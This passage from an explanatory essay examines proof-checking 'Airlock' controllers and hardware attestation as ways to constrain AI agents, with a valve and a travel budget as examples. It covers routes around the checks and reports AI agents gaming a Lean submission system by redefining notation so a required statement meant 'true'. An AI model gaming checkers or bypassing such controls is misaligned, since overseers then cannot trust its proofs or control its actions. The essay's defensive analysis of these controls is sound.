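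Here *s* is the state before the command, View(*s*) is the part of it that the AI system can see, and C is the safety rule. D(*i*, *s*, *s′*) means that, in the model, the command could lead from *s* to *s′* at some point while it runs. The statement therefore covers every state that fits the reading and everything the command could do from there. Without the part with ∃, a command with no outcomes in the model would pass automatically.

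A fixed list of permitted actions would be simpler, but it would reject some safe actions. For a three-night trip, a limit of 600 euros per night guarantees that the hotels cost less than 2,000 euros. But it also forbids spending 900 euros on the first night and 500 on each of the others, which totals 1,900.

### What the Lean proofs cover

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold from the moment it starts until it closes, even if the agent is malicious. The theorem has seven assumptions, given here for the valve:

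| Assumption | What it means for the valve |
|---|---|
| Sound checking | If the checker accepts a proof, the statement is true |
| Coverage | The model includes everything that can happen to the recorded state while a command runs |
| Initialization and control | The control routine starts from a safe state and keeps the tank safe between commands |
| Execution integrity | The controller follows the published algorithm and carries out exactly the command that the proof was about |
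| Fidelity | The controller's records stay true of the real tank |
| Adequacy | If the records are true and obey the rule, the tank is safe |
| Isolation | The AI system can affect the valve only through commands that the controller has checked |

A public repository contains the definitions, explicit assumptions and proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. Lean can confirm that the guarantees follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true of a particular tank, bank or hotel. Execution integrity is one of these assumptions, so anyone who deploys an Airlock has to show separately that its program follows the algorithm. Attestation helps by identifying the program.

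The theorem doesn't guarantee progress either, since an AI system that never finds a valid proof never opens the valve. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore want future tests to count completed tasks as well as violations, so that a system can't score well by rejecting everything. They haven't yet measured whether agents can find the proofs in time or at a reasonable cost.

### Ways around the check

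Suppose a maintenance laptop can open the valve without going through the checker, and somebody uses it to push the pressure above 10 bar. If the controller's records still show 8 bar, fidelity has failed. If the records show the rise but the model didn't allow for it, coverage has failed. The engineers could add the laptop's actions to the model, but then the pressure might exceed 10 bar after any command, so no command would have a valid proof. The control routine couldn't guarantee safety either.

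It is better to remove the agent's access. Ciliberto and colleagues run the agent in a container or a small virtual machine that can't reach the Airlock's files, memory or passwords. Its only network connection, if the contract allows one, is to the company that provides its AI model. They prove that anything that can happen while an isolated agent runs could also happen without it. Engineers can therefore analyse each tool once, and the result holds for every agent.

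Isolation has to cover indirect influence too. If the AI system shared a processor with the controller's software, it might delay the control routine just by keeping the processor busy. Isolation restricts only the AI system, not the maintenance staff's laptop, so the plant also has to make sure that only the controller can operate the valve.

For AI chips, the "interlock" design by Petrie and Aarne places the guarantee processor on the chip's data path, possibly in a modified network card, so the processor doesn't have to rely on what happens inside the chip. Developers can still get around the scheme by using chips without a guarantee processor.

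### The chain behind "the valve is safe"

The operator's claim depends on six links, and attestation helps with some much more than others:

| Link | What attestation provides | What else she needs |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is genuine | A signature that she can check | A sound protocol and a key that nobody has stolen |
| The measurement is of the certified build | The hash of the software | The correct reference hash |
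| That build is running now | The hash at the time of measurement | Protection against later changes, or a proof of execution |
| The checker is sound | The identity of the code | A proof about that code |
| Nothing bypasses the checker | Hashes of other software and settings on the device | Control over wiring, access and physical tampering |
| The specification is right | The hash of the rule, if the device measures it | People who understand the plant |

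Attestation helps most with the first two links. The third link still has a gap between when the device is checked and when it is used. The parties to the travel contract attest the Airlock before they sign, but the contract can run for 30 days.

The soundness link covers more than the checker's logic, because a valid proof is useless if it proves the wrong statement. Ciliberto and colleagues report that AI agents exploited changes to notation in one Lean submission system. For example, an agent could redefine a symbol so that the required statement meant "true", then prove that. The Airlock therefore builds the statement itself and never relies on the agent's notation. Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, a tool that compares submitted Lean proofs with their specifications, also guards against extra axioms and faulty proof-writing tools.

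The specification can fail even if every other link holds. A rule that limits pressure but not temperature might permit a command that overheats the tank. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for AI chips. If a model searches for security flaws, the chip can't detect whether its user intends to repair or exploit them.

### Evidence and enforcement

Attestation reports what software a device measured but doesn't stop other software from running. If malware takes over valve1, the operator's server may receive bad evidence or none, but the malware can still open the valve if the controller's output is live.

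The plant needs something that acts on the evidence, such as a separate relay that holds the valve shut unless the relay has a current permission from the operator's server. The server issues a permission only after it receives good evidence, and each permission expires after ten minutes. Malware that arrives just after a check can use the valve for at most ten minutes, unless it passes the next check. The relay has to verify permissions in hardware that the controller's software can't change, and a closed valve has to be safe for the tank.

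FlexHEGs could use expiry too. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could block the chip unless it installs a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months. They also describe a version that only verifies claims, which would not directly prevent a country from breaking an agreement but could let the other parties find out.

How strong the enclosure must be depends on whether the device only supplies evidence or enforces rules. Ansari argues that hardware for international agreements should aim to make tampering evident, much as nuclear inspections do, because no device is completely tamper-proof. That standard is reasonable for a device that only supplies evidence, but one that enforces rules, like the valve controller, needs an enclosure that disables the device when someone tampers with it.

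### Adding up the links

Suppose each of the six links holds with a probability of 99 per cent, and they fail independently. The chance that all six hold is

0.99⁶ ≈ 0.941

or about 94 per cent. To reach 99 per cent overall, each link would have to hold with a probability of about 99.83 per cent.

If the links share a key or a flaw, their failures are no longer independent, but this has a limited effect for a single controller. When each of the six links has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is at most 6 per cent, however the failures are related. The whole chain therefore holds with a probability of at least 94 per cent, rising to 99 per cent if all six links always fail together.

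Sharing a key is much more dangerous across many devices. Suppose the operator has 1,000 controllers with separate keys, and each key has a 1 per cent chance of leaking. She should expect about ten leaks, and there is practically no chance that every key leaks. If all the controllers share one key, there is a 1 per cent chance that an attacker can forge evidence for all 1,000 at once. The average number of compromised controllers is ten in both cases, but a plant that can survive ten compromised controllers may not survive 1,000.

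Ciliberto and colleagues suggest running several proof checkers and requiring all of them to accept, so that one sound checker is enough to block a false proof. If two checkers each have a 1 per cent chance of accepting a given false proof, and they fail independently, the chance that both accept it is 1 in 10,000. But if the same faulty code gives both checkers the wrong statement, the second checker adds no protection against that error.

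These percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate, because attackers look for the weakest link instead of choosing one at random.

### Can anyone prove that a physical system is safe?

Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety "the only path" to controllable artificial general intelligence. They argue that computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful enough AI may find.

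The argument works for a complete mathematical description of a machine but is less useful in practice. A device with 64 kilobytes of memory has 2⁵²⁴²⁸⁸ possible memory contents, so the shortest proof might be too long for anyone to find, and failing to find one doesn't show that the device is unsafe. A real valve may also differ from its description. Tegmark and Omohundro list formal models of tamper detection and provably valid sensors among the problems still to be solved.

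Dickson's main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is the gap between description and reality. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but verification couldn't guarantee the landing. Dickson cites figures showing that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly 20 per cent of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 per cent to about 40 per cent.

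Dickson's second objection is that the most serious threats are too complicated to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, one would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of a single very simple cell's life. Even with a perfect model, nobody could measure a body in enough detail to start the simulation.

A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that it argues against a stronger claim than the proposals make. Proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain pathogens doesn't require simulating the human body. This is a fair answer for properties that engineers can define precisely, such as the valve's pressure limit. But narrowing the property moves some of the risk into the specification, because the synthesiser might still make a dangerous virus that the specification doesn't list.

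Ciliberto and colleagues accept that a proof connects a system only to a model of it. Their answer is to reduce a broad claim about the world to a few narrow promises that somebody can check or take responsibility for. For payments, the Airlock records each spending limit before it asks the payment provider to authorise the payment. For every payment *j*,

*charged*ⱼ ≤ *authorised*ⱼ ≤ *recorded*ⱼ

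The Airlock's code can guarantee that the recorded limits add up to no more than 2,000 euros if nobody else can authorise payments or change the records. The actual charges will then also stay within 2,000 euros, as long as the provider never charges more than the Airlock authorised. The family still has to trust the provider, but only not to overcharge in this way.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that using verified software instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. That objection is strong against one part of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, in which the most powerful deployed systems would generally be verified programs rather than neural networks. It is weaker against a device that checks individual actions, because any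 AI model can propose the actions. The drawbacks of such a device are the time spent on proofs and the safe actions it blocks because nobody proves them safe in time.

### What cheaper proofs change

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to make formal verification fast and routine. Much of that has happened. According to Ciliberto and colleagues, AI systems now find formal proofs at scale, and researchers have used a language model to develop a substantial proof that a compiler is correct.

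That could remove some weaknesses in earlier attestation work. VRASED and Arm's prototype firmware, for example, relied on unverified compilers. It could also make it practical for developers to redo their proofs after every update. For the valve, an AI system could write a separate proof for each command while the operator waits, and the controller would not have to trust the AI because it checks each proof.

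When proofs become easier to produce, people still need other ways to find out whether a key has leaked, a chip matches its design or a pressure gauge is accurate. Dickson expected AI to arrive too late to help much with modelling the physical world, and better theorem provers don't show whether that expectation was right. A prover can work out the consequences of assuming that pressure rises by at most 0.1 bar per second, but someone has to measure the tank to check that assumption.

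The checker also needs to be more reliable when AI writes the proofs, since an AI system searching for valid proofs may find loopholes instead. People have to review the statements being proved carefully, even if they never read the proofs.

AI could help with that review. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest "formalizer agents" that translate a contract into formal rules, explain the rules in plain language and look for outcomes that the rules allow but nobody wants. If a travel contract asks for a flight and a hotel, such an agent might point out that the contract permits a flight in May and a hotel in June. For the valve, the agent might describe a tank at 9 bar that is hot enough to fail and ask the operator whether she meant her rule to allow this.
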